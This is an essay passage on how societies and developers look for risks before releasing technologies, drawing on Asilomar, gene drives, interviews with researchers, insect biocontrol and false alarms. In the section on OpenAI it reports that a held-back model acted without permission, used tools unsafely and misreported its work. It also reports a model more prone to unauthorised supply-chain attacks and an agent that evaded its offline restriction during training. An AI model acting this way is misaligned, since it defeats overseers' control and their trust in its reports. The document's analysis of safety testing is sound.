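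The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants wanted most of the work to resume, provided that each experiment's containment matched its estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
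| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth; laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into weakened bacteria | Gloves; air pressure lower than outside |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste |

They also deferred a few experiments altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, work with toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

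Asilomar, a famous example of scientists looking ahead, produced a safeguard but didn't uncover a hidden danger. The scientists who called for the pause had described the main danger months earlier. At the meeting, participants realised they could build bacteria and carrier DNA that would barely multiply outside a laboratory, and they expected this to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They also agreed to share the improved strains freely.

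The meeting was also useful because it identified what the participants didn't know. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether added DNA would help them survive. Molecular biologists didn't usually study these questions, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. Berg and colleagues also insisted that anyone relying on weakened bacteria must first test the weakness rigorously. Similar advice might have helped OpenAI before it relied on the isolation of its agents in July 2026.

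The fears have mostly not come true. Biologists have since carried out an enormous number of recombinant DNA experiments, and no known epidemic started with one. By the early 1980s, bacteria with a human gene were making insulin for patients. Either the precautions worked or the danger was small to begin with. A single history can't fully separate these explanations, but the later loosening of the rules allows a rough comparison. The US National Institutes of Health modelled its guidelines on the Asilomar recommendations, as the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* explains, and then relaxed them considerably over the next few years. If strict containment had been all that prevented a disaster, some harm should have appeared as the rules loosened. No known epidemic followed, which suggests that the first estimates of the danger were too high for most experiments, though researchers went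 on using weakened strains and the most dangerous work remained under tight control.

Being wrong did fairly little harm, because the pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Berg and colleagues had also called their risk levels interim and asked for yearly meetings to revise them, and they expected many of the hazards to look smaller with experience.

The narrow agenda was a more serious weakness. The summary statement is about organisms that might escape or infect someone by accident. It mentions that serious problems may arise when industry, medicine and agriculture use the methods on a large scale, but doesn't discuss biological weapons or changes to human genes. Better containment would not have stopped He Jiankui from editing embryos, because he meant the altered DNA to leave the laboratory in living children. The same is true of a gene drive, which is designed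 to spread.

### What the public has added

Supporters of public deliberation could reply that a broader group would have set a broader agenda. That is plausible but hard to test. To show that the public noticed something new, an organiser would have to list the experts' concerns beforehand and compare them with the concerns that participants raise.

The question about ticks at Esvelt's public meeting passes an informal version of this test, since he admitted that his team had never considered it. Such admissions are rare. Even so, a count of new concerns would tell us little, because a new question can have a reassuring answer, as this one did.

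Burkina Faso's decision to halt Target Malaria's work in August 2025 shows that opposition can stop a project before a gene drive reaches the wild, but not that the opponents had found an effect the scientists had overlooked. Researchers were already studying the best-known objection, that removing mosquitoes could upset the environment unpredictably. The halt also can't show who was right, because without a release in Burkina Faso there will be no damage to observe and no count of malaria cases prevented. A government may still be entitled to refuse a risk that scientists have already identified.

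Experts have also tried to anticipate problems without a public meeting. *Where Genome Editing and Artificial Intelligence Collide*, an opinion piece by Walter Johnson published by CSPO, a policy centre at Arizona State University, discusses a report that Johnson wrote with Eleonore Pauwels for the Wilson Center in Washington. Johnson and Pauwels imagined an AI that learns how genes cause disease, works out which combination would make the healthiest possible human, and recommends where to edit an embryo. They saw that the goal might later shift from health to physical or cognitive traits, and they asked how an AI would distinguish preventing a disease from enhancing a person.

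The piece appeared shortly after American researchers edited human embryos in 2017. Nine years later, Nucleus was advertising 14 IQ points, though through choosing among embryos rather than editing them. The piece therefore identified a real problem of specification early, using only expert imagination. But it is one forecast that someone remembered, and a fair test would also include forecasts that didn't come true.

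Johnson noted that experts had sought only limited public input on either technology. He also suggested that people might come to accept embryo editing if they thought of biology as a machine and of an edit as "debugging". If he is right, the organisers of a deliberation could shift its result by their choice of metaphor. They could check this by giving two randomly chosen panels the same evidence but using the engineering language with only one. If the panels reached very different verdicts, neither verdict would reliably show what the public thinks.

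### Researchers who mean to look ahead

Most research never gets a conference or public meeting about its risks, so whether anyone looks for side effects depends largely on the researchers. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their own work. Nine worked mainly in AI or closely related fields. All 20 had built systems, and nine had released at least one to the public.

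All 20 researchers said that researchers should think about unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so on their own initiative. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 had already seen their work have such consequences during testing or after release.

One researcher put a prototype online, expecting few people to notice. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights repairing it and answering critics on Twitter. Another changed research topic after Reddit users pointed out a problem in a video of the project. Thirteen of the 18 described how such an experience had affected their later decisions, and three of them had abandoned a project or an idea.

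The reasons researchers gave for not looking earlier resemble those Merton described. Publishing quickly helps researchers advance their careers. Some assumed that well-intentioned work needed less scrutiny, including one who saw no need to worry because the project was meant to reduce an existing harm. Students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors believed students were well prepared because they now take ethics courses.

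In the United States, university ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and federal rules prevent them from considering the study's effects on society. An AI project without human participants may never reach a board. Some people also thought, however, that the university's board would catch any problem.

In one interview, a researcher described a computer vision project that had made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and added, "that is kind of why they were funding us". The funder may have wanted this consequence, so it is hard to call it unforeseen. Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock, who argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" can help people avoid responsibility for foreseeable results.

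Conferences have tried to make researchers think ahead by requiring them to write about their work's possible effects on society. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked for a statement with each paper and later replaced it with a checklist that gives more guidance. The interviewees considered such statements a superficial first step. Researchers write them when the work is finished, reviewers rarely reject a paper because of them, and grant applicants have an obvious incentive to describe the effects favourably. Discussing the effects earlier can do more, as when one student's supervisor turned down an idea at the start of the doctorate because other people could misuse it.

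Do and colleagues' interviews are good evidence that researchers seldom look for unintended consequences, but they can't show how much researchers would find if they did. The researchers described their habits from memory, Do and colleagues chose them for variety rather than at random, and the study had no comparison group that had examined its projects systematically. Some of the 18 might have avoided trouble with an hour's thought, but others probably wouldn't have, and one said it was extremely difficult to predict what would go wrong without seeing a system in use.

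Designers have produced many aids to this kind of thinking, such as packs of cards that prompt a team to imagine whom its product might affect. Do and colleagues observe that people often assume these methods work, though they may be difficult to evaluate. The number of harms a team lists is a poor measure, especially now that a language model can list a hundred in a minute. If three serious harms later occurred and the list included two of them, the team would still have had to pick those two out of a hundred in advance. Spending a working day on each item would take about five months, so a useful review has to rank the harms as well as list them.

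### A model that OpenAI held back

Testing allows a comparison that meetings and interviews do not, because a developer can give the same tasks to a new system and an old one. OpenAI did this before the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the update.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the tests found the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name.

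The model had improved in another respect. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain described safety as a trade-off. An agent's persistence is useful when the obstacle is a software error but dangerous when the obstacle is a missing permission. Someone who measured only persistence would have seen steady progress, as did the breeders who measured hens only in single cages.

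This is some of the better evidence for scrutiny before release, because the tests found a fault and OpenAI acted on it, at some commercial cost. In April 2025, the company had released the flattering version of GPT-4o although expert testers felt that something was off. But the evidence is limited because OpenAI itself chose the tests, decided what counted as good enough and announced the result. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was. And since nobody outside the company used it, we can't know how much harm the decision prevented.

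Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra after a short delay of nearly two months. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems shortly before it shelved GPT-6.1, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

Tests had already changed OpenAI's plans once that summer. In August, the company said it could not "rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of cyberattack ability it classes as "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September, it concluded that the model had reached that level but still released it, with restrictions. Tests can therefore change how a company releases a system without preventing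 the release.

### Two tests, two answers

How much a comparison with an earlier model reveals depends on the tasks used. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But in simulated tests, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on.

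Both findings could be correct, because a model may be more careful in ordinary office tasks but more dangerous in a simulated network where an attack would help it succeed. If OpenAI had been the only tester, the public would have heard only that the model had improved. Two organisations examined the same pair of models and reached different conclusions, which is a stronger argument for outside evaluators than the general claim that outsiders see more.

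Testing a capable agent is also risky. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. Most of the delay came after the alarm, whereas Wiener had worried that an operator wouldn't know when to press the off switch.

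### When the test finds the harm and nobody minds

Biologists who use insects to control weeds have long tested them before release, which is irreversible. They import an insect that eats the weed in its native country and offer it a range of plants in quarantine to find out what else it eats. They usually start with the weed's closest relatives and include important crops. In some tests the insect can choose among plants, and in others it must eat the one it is given or starve.

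Governments in North America released the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* in the late 1960s to control European thistles that had invaded pastures. Tests before the release had shown that it could also develop on thistles in a genus that includes many native North American species. The authorities expected the weevil to prefer the weeds, and few people then considered native thistles worth protecting. The weevil spread to the native thistles and seriously reduced the seed production of some of them.

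The test revealed the effect before release, but the importance of that effect was misjudged. More feeding trials would not have corrected the mistake, but a botanist at the meeting who cared about native thistles might have. At Esvelt's public meeting, by contrast, a resident raised the question and specialists were needed to answer it.

Discussion is good for raising questions and deciding which answers are acceptable, while testing is good for answering questions people have already raised. OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and the first DNA check on the hornless bulls missed the bacterial plasmid, because nobody had designed them to look for those faults. Neither fault was especially difficult to detect once someone had thought of it.

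Discussion can raise many concerns without showing which are real, while a definite test result can make people too confident about everything the test left out. Discussion is therefore of limited use if nobody is assigned to check the concerns, and so are tests whose designers never talked to the people a release would affect.

### Warnings that proved mistaken

Scrutiny can also do harm by raising false alarms. The European Environment Agency's first collection of ignored warnings, from 2001, contained only justified ones. The second, from 2013, was meant to fill that gap. In its chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner look for cases in which governments acted against a danger that turned out not to exist.

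They define a regulatory false positive as a case where a regulator suspected a risk and took measures against it, and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the risk was not there. On the scale they use, high confidence begins at 67 per cent. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 alleged false alarms. After checking each against scientific reviews, they accepted four and put the other 84 in the first five categories below.

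| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| The evidence is still unsettled | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | Nuclear power, where waste and cost also mattered |
| Removing one risk would create another | Nitrites in bacon, which may promote cancer but prevent botulism |
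| False alarm | Saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people |

The first two categories each contain about a third of the cases. Besides saccharin, the accepted false alarms are the 1976 American swine flu campaign, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because officials expected a crop disease to devastate the harvest again. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already reported the same count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against precaution.

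Most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics who complain of needless alarms and excessive regulation, which mostly answers the objection that supporters of precaution chose convenient cases. But Hansen and Tickner did the sorting that determined the result.

Cox (2007) attacks this step in *Regulatory False Positives*. He welcomes the idea of checking how often precaution goes wrong, but argues that the 2007 study called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says it treated disputed statistical associations as proof of cause and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. By those standards, a danger that doesn't exist could count as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that their judgments were partly subjective and that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they remain confident in the overall picture.

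The unsettled cases alone would raise the number of false alarms from four to more than 30 if all of them turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one. Some would not count, because no regulator acted on them. Even so, "four out of 88" is better read as the number of false alarms Hansen and Tickner consider proven than as an estimate of how many there were.

The definition also excludes harm from public alarm that doesn't lead to regulation. The false claim about the MMR vaccine led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, the case counts as an unregulated alarm and not as a false positive. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone asking whether open discussion of a technology can frighten people away from something beneficial should count it.

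Somebody had already called each of the 88 cases a false alarm, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false either. Finding that rate would require starting with every warning, including those that everyone now accepts. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 new products would do serious harm, and that a review raises a warning about 80 per cent of the harmful products and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

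| | Harmful products | Harmless products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 warnings, 95 (about 70 per cent) are false. If everyone acts on the warnings, the review prevents 40 harms but leads to 95 mistaken responses, so it is worthwhile if preventing a harm does more than about 2.4 times as much good as a mistaken response does damage. The share of false alarms therefore doesn't show by itself whether scrutiny is useful, and a review could keep that share low by warning only about the most obvious dangers.

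The harm from a mistaken warning depends heavily on how people respond to it. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. The outbreak fitted three theories of the time about when epidemics return. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population of about 200 million. Some 40 million people received the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

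Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But when the government's vaccine advisers met in March, one of them suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some accounts say that the director of the disease-control agency and a few members considered it during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. That was a serious objection, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks began. Still, the full committee could have asked how to speed up distribution. If the vaccine had been stored and no epidemic had come, the mistaken warning would have wasted money and vaccine, but the vaccine would not have killed anyone.
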